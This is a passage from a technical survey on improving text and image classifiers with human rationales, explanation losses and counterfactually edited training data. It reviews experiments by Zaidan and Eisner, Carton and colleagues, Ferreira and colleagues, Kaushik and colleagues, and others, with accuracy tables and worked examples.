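If highlighting doubles the time per review, labeling 800 reviews and highlighting rationales in half of them takes as long as labeling 1,200 reviews without rationales. The classifier trained on those 800 reviews did at least as well as one trained on 1,600 plain labels. It scored 0.7 points higher, but that difference is too small to mean much on 200 test reviews.

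### Predicting the rationale as well as the label

Deleting a phrase from a text is easy, but pixels have no natural blank value. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore replaced the contrast examples with a second prediction task. Their training maximises

Σ log p(label | text, θ) + C Σ log p(rationale | text, label, θ, φ)

Here θ contains the classifier's word weights. The parameters φ describe the annotator's habits, such as how long the highlights are and whether they end at a punctuation mark. The rationale term also depends on θ, because an annotator is more likely to highlight words that strongly support the label. If the annotator keeps highlighting "great", training can account for this only by raising the weight of "great" in the classifier.

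Zaidan and Eisner deliberately gave φ no feature for words like "great", because the model could then have learned to predict the highlights without changing how it classified reviews. A neural network that predicts labels and rationales through separate output layers lacks this safeguard, so it may learn to find the rationale and still base its label on something else.

The constant C prevents the rationales from dominating training. It is needed because 100 reviews have 100 labels but about 74,000 words to mark as inside or outside a rationale. Without C, the model became better at predicting rationales and noticeably worse at predicting labels. C was typically between 1/300 and 1/50. With 100 training reviews, the method raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for each of four annotators, compared with 1 to 3 points for the deletion method.

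Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested a neural version on the same reviews. Their network estimates how likely each sentence is to be part of a rationale and gives likely sentences more weight when classifying the review. It reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a network that learned its sentence weights from labels alone. The difference is three reviews out of 200, and they kept the best of several runs.

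They also asked people which network's top three sentences better supported its answer. On 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, people preferred the network trained on rationales 43% of the time, preferred the other network 20% of the time, and otherwise called them equal. But when both networks were wrong, the one trained on rationales tended to choose sentences that supported the wrong answer, though the sample was small.

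### Classifying from the rationale alone

A stricter design uses two networks. The extractor selects part of the text as the rationale, and the predictor classifies the text from that part alone. The extractor learns from human rationales which passages to select. The predictor therefore cannot use a shortcut that lies outside the selection.

The extractor can still pass information through the words it selects. For example, it could select a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one, and the predictor could give the right label without seeing any opinion. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, add that the selection may omit evidence and that such systems are generally less accurate because the predictor sees only part of the input.

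Their alternative trains both networks together for accuracy, agreement with human rationales, and good scores on the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures described earlier. They report better results on familiar and out-of-distribution data. The 11% gain they highlight on one data set is in a composite score that also includes explanation quality, not in accuracy itself.

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) investigated why human rationales often fail to improve accuracy. The experiments used three data sets, MultiRC for reading comprehension, FEVER for judging whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, and E-SNLI for natural language inference. The extractor and the predictor were both BERT models.

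| Data set | BERT without rationales | Extractor trained to match human rationales | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Training the extractor to match the human rationales word by word lowered accuracy on two of the three data sets. But the rationales still contained useful information. When Carton and colleagues showed only the human rationales to a BERT model trained on full MultiRC texts, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%.

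They then damaged the rationales to see which errors mattered. Removing about 40% of the rationale words eliminated the advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. For accuracy, the training loss should therefore penalize the extractor more for omitting rationale words than for including irrelevant ones.

Many rationales also lacked the information BERT needed. Given only the rationale, BERT answered wrongly in 26% of MultiRC cases, although it could answer about a quarter of those correctly from the full text. For the FEVER claim that Legendary Entertainment was a subsidiary of Warner Bros., for example, the annotator had left out the passage that identified the Wanda Group as the parent company.

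The best MultiRC variant counted errors on rationale words five times as heavily as errors on other words. It selected whole sentences and marked them as important instead of hiding the rest. It recovered 78% of the rationale words, compared with 53% for the standard extractor. Its 3-point gain over plain BERT was the best result among 72 variants and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The small gain on E-SNLI was not significant.

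This variant also agreed better with the human rationales overall, so the result is not a reason to avoid using them. The problem was giving every word the same importance. The variant was more accurate, but its predictor can see the whole text and may still use a shortcut outside the marked sentences, so it loses the guarantee that motivated the design.

Carton and colleagues also tried ignoring the rationales from which BERT could not find the answer. This hardly changed accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it by about one point on the other two data sets, possibly because it left the extractor with fewer examples.

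### Sufficiency as a guide to which rationales help

Kamp and colleagues found sufficiency scores a poor guide to which tasks would benefit from rationales. They divided their six data sets into 14 tasks, which covered argument recognition, film-review sentiment, hate speech, language inference, and whether a sentence contained a given type of phrase or name. They trained four models of 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) three times on each task.

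They used rationales for *attention regularisation*, which penalises the classifier when the attention weights in its last layer differ from the human rationale. This is a simple case of the explanation losses in the next section. They also trained a separate model to recognise which words belonged to a rationale, which showed how easily a model could learn the annotators' choices. They did not use this model to predict the label.

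Attention regularisation raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Only 10 of these gains looked consistent across the three runs: five for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. These counts are rough because there were so few runs.

The most encouraging result came from argument recognition, where a classifier can easily learn the vocabulary of its training topics instead of the structure of an argument. Regularisation raised BERT's F1 on unseen topics from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its 0.82 on familiar topics. But it lowered the average scores of the other three models on the same test by 3 to 7%. The study included no other comparison between familiar and unseen topics.

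BERT tended to benefit more from regularisation on data sets with more sufficient rationales. The correlation was −0.49 (negative because lower scores mean higher sufficiency), but with six data sets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed a weak relationship or none. Sufficiency also did not predict how well a model could learn to recognise the rationale words.

Individual examples showed the opposite of the expected pattern. On arguments about new topics, the regularised BERT did best where the rationale alone was least sufficient. Its accuracy was 62 points higher on the tenth of examples with the least sufficient rationales than on the tenth with the most sufficient.

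This is partly due to arithmetic, because in a two-label task the sufficiency score for the correct label can exceed 0.5 only if the original model already classified the full text correctly.

A small trial is probably a better guide. In the film-review experiment, highlighting just 200 reviews produced a significant gain at every training size up to 1,200.

### Training on written reasons

Highlighting can show which words matter but not how they relate to each other. Suppose one sentence describes a couple playing in the tide with their son, and another says the family is sitting down to dinner. An annotator can explain in writing that the family cannot do both at once.

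In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six language models of 140 to 774 million parameters to give a label followed by a reason. The human-written reasons used for training came from data sets for natural language inference and common-sense questions. Because the reason follows the label, it can improve the model's answers only by changing the model's parameters during training.

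The researchers tested for shortcuts directly. For language inference, they used HANS, the test with misleading word overlap described earlier, and sentence pairs that people had edited to change the correct label. For both tasks, they also selected test examples that contained words associated with one answer but had a different correct answer.

With little training data, the reasons sometimes reduced reliance on shortcuts. When BART-large was trained on 1,000 language inference examples, reasons raised its accuracy by 1.8 points on the edited pairs and by 2.0 on the examples with misleading words, but its score on HANS stayed near 50%. Shuffling the reasons among the examples turned these gains into losses of 2.1 and 2.5 points, so the benefit depended on the content of the reasons.

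With more data, up to 100,000 examples, reasons tended to increase reliance on shortcuts. Accuracy on the misleading examples fell for the BART and GPT-2 models except BART-large. Both T5 models did worse on HANS at every data size. Results for common-sense questions were more mixed, but reasons generally hurt the smaller models and both T5 models when training used all 7,598 questions. The larger model in each family usually benefited more or was hurt less.

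Across models and data sizes, the change on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27 with the change on the edited pairs, so a gain on one test for shortcuts is weak evidence of a gain on another.

A model can use a reason more directly if it writes the reason before the answer. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B this way on 18 data sets, with 20,000 examples from each. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasons, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. Compared with training on answers alone, this raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics data sets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 data sets overall.

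To find the cause, they replaced each reason with a meaningless sequence of the same length. The harm disappeared, so it came from the content of the reasons and not from the extra text. They also examined 100 questions that the model answered correctly only when trained without reasons. In 75 cases the reasoning was illogical or missed the point, and in 23 it restated the question. Only two answers contradicted the reasoning.

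In one case, the model had to classify a news story about a technology company postponing a conference. It wrote about the company's business decisions and answered "business", but the correct label was "science/technology". An answer can follow from its stated reason and still depend on the wrong evidence. But Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence, so their experiments don't show whether reasons made the model more or less dependent on shortcuts.

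*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) identified another cause of harm, which is that language-model training usually averages the loss over all tokens. If a label takes one token and its reason takes 99, the label contributes 1% of the terms in the loss. Zaidan and Eisner had corrected the same imbalance with their constant C.

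Shi and colleagues calculated one average loss for labels and another for reasons, then added the two. They tested this on Chinese language-understanding tasks with reasons written by a larger model. A 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 73.4% on five tasks when trained on labels alone and 68.1% when a reason followed each label. With separate losses it reached 77.0%. Training with reasons on some tasks also improved performance on unseen tasks, though this does not test whether the models used fewer shortcuts.

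### When rationales are worth collecting

Rationales help most when a model learns too little from the labels alone. Carton and colleagues saw the largest gain on MultiRC, the data set where plain BERT did worst. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with written reasons, which helped more when accuracy after training on answers alone was lower.

The formula they fitted to this relationship appears to be missing a minus sign, because as printed it predicts a gain on every task. With the sign corrected, it predicts that reasons stop helping once accuracy without them reaches about 84%. That figure comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and may not apply to others.

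The effect of data size depends on the method. Highlighted phrases improved the film-review classifiers with as few as 20 reviews and as many as 1,600. Experiments by Ross, Peters and Marasović suggest that written reasons can hurt performance beyond a few thousand examples, at least for small models. With more labels, a model may learn what it would have learned from the reasons, which would explain why the benefit shrinks but not why the reasons would do harm.

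The number of shortcuts in the data may also matter. Ross, Peters and Marasović counted 3,496 features associated with a label in their language-inference data and 43 in the common-sense questions, and suggest that this difference could explain the larger effects on language inference. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on three data sets with strong shortcuts and tested them on clean data. Its method of learning from given reasons did better than training without explanations or with a penalty on gradients.

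How complete the annotations need to be also depends on the method. If an annotator overlooks a phrase, the deletion method of Zaidan and colleagues loses only one constraint. They found no notable difference between highlighting some phrases in every review and highlighting all of them in a fraction of the reviews. But if a predictor receives only the rationale, an overlooked phrase may be the evidence it needs.

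Combining the phrases marked by several annotators can make a rationale more complete. In the film-review study, annotators marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average, and 75 to 91% of each person's phrases overlapped with someone else's. For hate speech, Kamp and colleagues compared using words that any annotator had marked with using only words that all had marked. Using words marked by any annotator gave an equal or larger improvement on all four models. On ModernBERT, the improvement was 22% rather than 14%.

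Rationales can also introduce a shortcut. E-SNLI's annotators received different highlighting instructions for different labels, so which words are highlighted can reveal the label, regardless of what the words mean. After BERT was trained on both these rationales and the full texts, it was almost 100% accurate on the rationales alone. Carton and colleagues think label leakage probably explains this accuracy. Annotation instructions should therefore be the same for every label.

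Written explanations also need to be chosen carefully. With 1,000 common-sense questions, explanations of why the right option was correct raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and shortening them did not remove the harm.

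## Penalising explanations that point to the wrong features

The contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues strengthen the words that an annotator marked but put no limit on the other words. An *explanation loss* does limit them. It adds a penalty to training wherever an attribution method's scores disagree with the annotator's rationale:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attribution method has to be differentiable so that training can change the scores by adjusting the model's parameters. Inputs to the finished model don't need annotations.

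The two-feature model from the first section shows what such a penalty can do. Suppose an annotator marks x₂ as irrelevant, and the explanation loss is the square of the input gradient for x₂. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so this gradient is simply w₂ and the penalty is λw₂². The best weights now solve

2w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ + (2 + λ)w₂ = 1

The solution is w₁ = (1 + λ)/(3 + 2λ) and w₂ = 1/(3 + 2λ), so the weight on the intended feature is 1 + λ times the weight on the shortcut.

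| λ | Weight on intended feature | Weight on shortcut | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.005 | 84.4% | 83.9% |

If λ, the weight on the explanation penalty, were chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, it would be set to zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the label loss have similar magnitudes. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ the penalty outweighed the label loss and the model guessed at random.

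### The input-gradient penalty

For neural networks, Ross and colleagues use a mask A that is 1 for each feature an annotator considers irrelevant to an example and 0 elsewhere. Their explanation loss adds up, over all examples and features,

(A × ∂/∂x Σₖ log pₖ)²

where pₖ is the model's probability for class k. They penalise gradients on irrelevant features instead of rewarding gradients on relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be.

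They chose log probabilities because these worked best in practice, and a two-class model suggests why. Let p be the probability of the first class, computed by passing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ through the logistic function. The gradients for the shortcut are then

∂p/∂x₂ = p(1 − p)w₂
∂/∂x₂ [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p)w₂

At p = 0.99, the first gradient is only 0.0099w₂, so a penalty on it would nearly vanish once the model was confident, however large w₂ was. The second gradient is −0.98w₂. A penalty on the second would vanish at p = 0.5, where that gradient is zero, but a trained classifier is confident on most of its training examples.

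Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with planted shortcuts. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten MNIST digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, while the same network trained and tested without squares scored 96%. Penalising the gradients inside the squares restored test accuracy to the same level.

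A second data set joined four measurements of flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that either group of features predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered the accuracy of ordinarily trained models from 92% to 81%, averaged over 350 random splits. Models trained with a penalty on those four features scored almost the same with and without them.

The third experiment used tiny artificial images that either of two rules could classify, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising it for relying on the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch contained some of the annotated images, 50 were enough.

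### Finding several models without annotations

In all three experiments the researchers knew where the shortcut was. When nobody knows, Ross and colleagues train a series of models. They train the first one normally and record, for each example, the features whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest gradient. They penalise the second model for using those features, the third for using features that either of the first two used, and so on until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then inspects the models and picks one.

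On the artificial images, the first two models learned the two rules and the third did no better than chance. On the digits, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on images without squares, even though no annotation had marked the squares. Some later models used the squares again. The procedure therefore produces candidate models, but choosing among them still requires either a person who can recognise the intended evidence or a test set in which the shortcut fails.

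### Why a small gradient is not enough

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. In the digit data, the square has shade 230 for a 1 and 205 for a 2, with nothing in between. A network could give one constant output for shades near 230 and another for shades near 205, switching abruptly at 217. Its gradient for the square would be zero on every training image, yet repainting the square from 230 to 205 could change the answer.

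The penalty worked on these digits presumably because small networks tend to learn smoother functions than that. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show how much the penalty depends on this smoothness. They trained a network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal coordinate should matter, and penalised the gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes ran vertically past each training point, as the penalty required, but curved in between. It straightened only when they also added a strong general penalty on the network's weights.

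They prove a related result for Gaussian processes, statistical models that let the analyst set how quickly the function may vary. Even if the output's gradient with respect to the shortcut is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut can still change the output, by an amount that grows with the size of the change and with how quickly the function may vary. Forcing the whole function to be smooth reduces this effect but also weakens the response to the intended features.

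Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, object that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary and treat the model as fixed. They instead constrain influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if its training data changed slightly. They report that this corrects a classifier considerably faster than gradient penalties and gives better explanations. Heo and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because its code was not public and it is hard to reimplement.

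Their own answer is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the correct label anyway. If m marks the irrelevant features, the loss for an example becomes

loss(x) + α × max loss(x + ε × m)

where the maximum runs over all changes ε up to a chosen size κ. One way to approximate it is to search for the most harmful change by gradient steps. Another is to compute bounds on the output over the whole range of changes, which works only for small networks. Averaging over random noise is the cheapest option and did worst in most of their tests.

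Perturbing irrelevant features works poorly when there are many of them. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear case with D irrelevant features that each equal the label exactly and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature and 0.10 for 90 of them. The weight falls because the model can average out the noise across the irrelevant features, and an image with half its pixels irrelevant has far more than 90 of these.

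The table gives their results for the worst group, averaged over three runs. The digit images had a coloured half that revealed the label in training. In the leaf images, the background was the shortcut, and the test images had a constant colour in its place. In the skin-lesion images, a coloured patch appeared next to about half of the benign lesions.

| Training method | Digits | Leaf disease | Skin lesions |
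|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Most harmful perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

On the digits, neither method came close to solving the problem alone, and the gradients partly explain why. The gradient penalty shrank the model's response to everything, so although the median gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, it was still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit. A model trained with bounds on the output had a much larger gradient on the decoy, 6.7, but this was only 5% of its gradient on the digit. The absolute size of a gradient is therefore a poor measure of how much a shortcut matters relative to the intended evidence.

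In the skin-lesion results, the gradient penalty also made the model worse at detecting cancers, which the worst-group figure does not show. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. With both methods together, accuracy on cancers was 70.4%. A clinic might well prefer the ordinary model because it missed fewer cancers, even though it relied on the patch.

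### Text classifiers on new data

The evidence is more mixed for ordinary text, where annotators mark the words that justify the answer, than for planted shortcuts, which are easy to mark. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained BigBird, a transformer, on short film reviews and tested it on reviews of products, businesses and films from other collections. They compared three attribution methods and six ways of measuring disagreement between the attributions and the annotators' marked words.

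None of the explanation losses significantly improved accuracy on the familiar reviews, but several improved it on new ones. The loss using input-times-gradient, with mean absolute difference as the measure, raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. Consistency on contrast sets, a more direct test of whether the model uses the intended evidence, rose from 73.9% to 81.5%.

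On natural language inference, the same loss raised the F1 score on an unfamiliar data set from 46.2 to 52.4, but raised consistency on contrast sets only from 16.8% to 17.5%. A third attribution method, in which a separate model learns to extract the rationale, often made results worse.

Automatic or sparse annotations did surprisingly well. On new data sets and contrast sets, a general list of sentiment words, applied automatically to every review, worked about as well as rationales for individual reviews, though it did worse on artificial tests of specific language skills. Annotating only the 5% of reviews with the lowest importance scores from the ordinary model gave a score of 96.5% on the long film reviews. Annotating 15% or 50%, chosen the same way, gave slightly lower scores, which suggests that chance differences between runs affect these comparisons.

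Joshi and colleagues also timed the annotators. Highlighting a rationale took 110 seconds per review when the label was already known, and labelling a new review took 141 seconds. They estimate that 30 minutes of highlighting helps on unseen data about as much as 24 hours of labelling. On the contrast sets, consistency barely changed from its initial 71.8%, reaching 72.2% after the half hour of highlighting and 71.6% after the day of labelling. After 48 hours, it was 77.1% with labelling and 73.4% with highlighting.

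These results come from three runs per method, and the ordinary model's accuracy on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so one bad run could account for much of the gain.

### Image classifiers guided by boxes

Drawing a box around an object is much faster than tracing its outline. Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four explanation losses that use such boxes. Their preferred one, the energy loss, maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. Another common loss rewards models for giving equal importance to everything in the box, including patches of background in its corners. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected models trained with the energy loss but harmed those trained with the other.

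On two standard photograph collections, they generally found a trade-off between accuracy and keeping attributions inside the boxes. This is to be expected when the test photographs contain the same helpful backgrounds as the training photographs.

The researchers tested for shortcuts using pictures of birds in which every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land. With boxes on a random 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, averaged over four runs. They then trained the model to classify the background and ignore the bird, and worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. The loss thus moved the model towards whichever feature the researchers chose. But even with only two options to choose between, the background still misled the model on almost half of the waterbirds over land.

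ALIGN, the system introduced in *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trains a second network to produce the mask instead of using annotators. This network is trained to select a small, smooth region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the correct class, while the rest of the image is not. The classifier is then trained to match its attributions to the mask, and training alternates between the two networks. Masks from a general-purpose segmentation program lowered accuracy, compared with using no masks, on all four parts of VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources.

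Hong and colleagues trained models on one source in VLCS and tested them on another. ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations, but in only 1 of 12 on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations. Its average accuracy was 65.9% on VLCS, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training, and 31.8% on Terra Incognita, compared with 31.1%.

ALIGN is also unlikely to remove shortcuts reliably, because its masks come from the same images and labels as the classifier and so add no information about which features are intended. In the digit experiment, a mask that selected a small grey square revealing the label would meet every requirement for a good mask. The method can help only when the intended evidence is more compact than the shortcut, such as when the evidence is an animal and the shortcut is its surroundings.

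### Satisfying the loss while using other words

Ferreira and colleagues asked whether an explanation loss makes a model rely more on the marked words at all. They used the same model as Joshi and colleagues, the same training reviews and the same measure of disagreement, but trained each version with 15 random seeds. Most of the earlier gain on the long film reviews disappeared:

| Explanation loss on | Three runs, accuracy (Joshi and colleagues) | Fifteen runs, F1 (Ferreira and colleagues) |
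|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 91.0 ± 4.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 93.1 ± 2.4 |
| Input-times-gradient | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 91.1 ± 3.4 |

A gain of about two points remained for top-layer attention, and smaller gains remained on three other collections. The penalty seems to have helped mainly by making very bad runs rarer.

To find out what the models relied on, Ferreira and colleagues compared human rationales with scores from attribution methods not used in training. They also trained models under a stricter rule that required the explanation loss to stay close to the lowest value reachable by training on that loss alone, rather than adding it to the classification loss. The table lists this as "forced" agreement. Agreement is on a scale where random attribution scores get 50.

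| | Ordinary | Attention loss | Attention, forced | Rollout, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Agreement: attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Agreement: input-times-gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| Agreement: ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Agreement: DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
| F1, familiar reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
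| F1, long film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 |

The loss on top-layer attention more than doubled agreement for the attention scores it penalised. Agreement did not change for rollout, input-times-gradient or DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network. It rose by 5.5 points for ALTI, so there may have been some real change, but this was small compared with the 43-point rise for attention. Forcing even closer agreement produced much the same pattern.

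A transformer can attend only to the right words in its top layer and still rely on the wrong ones. Suppose a review calls a film set in Rome "superb", the annotator marks only "superb", and films set in Rome happen to get good reviews in the training data. In the first layer of a two-layer model, the position of "superb" can take in information from "Rome". In the second layer, the position that produces the answer attends only to "superb". Top-layer attention then matches the annotator's rationale perfectly, so the explanation loss is zero, although the answer still depends on "Rome".

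Attention rollout would reveal the dependence. If "superb" attends only to "Rome" in the first layer, rollout gives each of the two words 0.25 and the answer position the remaining 0.5. A loss on rollout also acts directly on the attention weights in every layer, so it is harder to satisfy in this way. Ferreira and colleagues' layer-by-layer scores support the explanation. With the loss on top-layer attention, agreement improved only in the top layer.

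Adding a loss on rollout had little effect. Agreement rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, and the explanation loss stayed at twice the value that training on it alone could reach. Only forced agreement changed the model, bringing the explanations from all the attribution methods closer to the human rationales. But F1 fell by about three points on familiar reviews and by an average of about two across the four unfamiliar collections. Forced agreement on input-times-gradient did even worse, scoring 75.8 on the long film reviews and varying widely between runs.

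The models that relied most on the marked words did not do best on new data. Across runs, neither agreement with rationales nor F1 on familiar reviews predicted F1 on unfamiliar ones, so a developer could not have used either to pick the best model.

The study shows that a better score on the penalised attribution method is not evidence of a change in reliance. It does not show that relying on the intended evidence is harmful. A heuristic produced the training rationales, and they may have left out words that matter, which was the more damaging kind of error in the experiments of Carton and colleagues. The study also covers only one model and one task, and its data contain no known shortcut comparable to the grey squares or the water behind the birds.

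The problem may be less severe in image classifiers. Rao and colleagues found that a loss on the last layers of a network also improved attributions at the input pixels, often nearly as much as a loss on the pixels themselves. Their main models were convolutional networks, in which each position in the last layer still corresponds roughly to one region of the image, so information is probably less able to move into the marked area unnoticed.

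### Checking a model after training

A developer who has trained a model with an explanation loss therefore needs measurements that the training could not have adapted to. The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

1. Train comparison models with the same settings but no explanation loss, and others with the rationales shuffled among the examples. Use many random seeds for each, since three were too few for the film reviews. If shuffled rationales help as much as real ones, the benefit comes from general regularisation and not from what the annotators marked.
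2. Compare the explanation loss with the lowest value that training on it alone can reach. If a large gap remains, as it did for rollout, the experiment has not yet tested what happens when the model's explanations match the rationales.
3. Score the model with several attribution methods that the training did not use, including at least one that follows information through all layers. For gradients, look at the ratio between irrelevant and relevant features as well as the absolute size.
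4. Edit the suspected shortcut in real inputs by as much as it varies in practice, keep the correct answer the same, and measure how far the output moves. If training already used perturbations, use a different kind here: after training with noise in the background, for example, swap in real backgrounds from other photographs. Then edit the intended evidence so that the correct answer changes, and check that the model's answer changes with it.
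5. Report accuracy separately for each combination of label and shortcut, so that a loss like the one on cancerous lesions does not disappear in an average.

When attributions and image edits give conflicting results, the edits are usually better evidence because they measure reliance directly. Suppose a penalty raises the share of attribution on the bird from 40% to 80%, but swapping the background still changes the answer on 54 of 200 pictures, down from 60. This suggests that the model relies on the background almost as much as before, even though the heat maps look much better.

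## Editing inputs so that the correct answer changes

A model can lower an explanation loss without changing what it relies on, because the loss acts on attribution scores. Another approach is to change the training data. A *counterfactual edit* changes one chosen feature of an input and leaves the rest as it was. If an editor changes the intended evidence, the correct answer changes too, so any shortcut in the input now appears with a different label. *Counterfactually augmented data (CAD)* is training data that includes these edited copies with their new labels. The model trains on it with the ordinary loss.

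The two-feature example from the first section shows why this can work. An editor takes an example with label y, changes x₁ from y plus noise to −y plus the same noise, relabels the copy −y, and leaves x₂ alone. The product of x₂ and the label averages 1 on the originals and −1 on the copies, so it averages 0 on the combined data. The product of x₁ and x₂ averages 0 for the same reason. The best weights now solve

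2w₁ + 0w₂ = 1
0w₁ + 2w₂ = 0

which gives w₁ = 1/2 and w₂ = 0. The model's accuracy is 84.1% whatever happens to the shortcut. The editor did not have to know that x₂ existed, only to leave it alone. However, the calculation assumes that the edit changes all of the intended evidence.

### How people wrote the edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit IMDb film reviews. They left out the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to make the opposite label correct, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and "3 stars" with "8 stars". Others hinted at sarcasm by putting praise in quotation marks.

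The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the opinion had not changed or the text was spam. They kept one acceptable revision per review, chosen at random, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Workers earned $0.65 for a revision, which took about five minutes in pilot studies.

For natural language inference they used SNLI, a crowdsourced collection in which each premise describes a scene. Some workers edited only the hypothesis, and others edited only the premise. Each worker wrote one version for each of the two other labels. For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors", and a worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field" to make it a contradiction. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The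 training set had 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

### Accuracy on original, edited and new data

The table compares classifiers trained on 1,700 original reviews and their edited copies with classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
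| Linear SVM, with edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Training on the edits lowered accuracy on familiar reviews by less than two points and raised it on all three kinds of unfamiliar text. Across five models and three unfamiliar collections, it raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. The large gains on edited reviews are weaker evidence, because the test edits followed the same instructions as the training edits and probably share their wording patterns.

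When trained only on original reviews, the linear model gave "horror" one of its strongest negative weights and "romantic" one of its strongest positive weights. Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they appeared equally often with both labels and stopped predicting the label. A linear model trained on reviews with the edited passages removed still reached 57.8% accuracy on intact reviews, which shows that the unedited text contained shortcuts even though it was compatible with either opinion.

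On language inference, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on either 8,300 original pairs or 8,300 pairs that included edits. Including the edits raised accuracy on pairs with an edited premise from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered it on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. They did not test these models on inference data from another source.

### Replacing the edited words with noise

In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tested whether the edited words are the intended evidence. They reasoned from linear models, where noise in one feature shifts weight to the others. In the two-feature example, doubling the variance of the noise in x₁ changes the weights from 1/3 each to 0.2 on x₁ and 0.4 on the shortcut. Replacing the intended words in the training reviews with random words should therefore make a model rely more on shortcuts and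 hurt its performance most on unfamiliar text. Replacing the other words should have the opposite effect.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers replaced all the words of one kind.

| Model | Words replaced in training | IMDb reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Edited | −11 | −28.7 |
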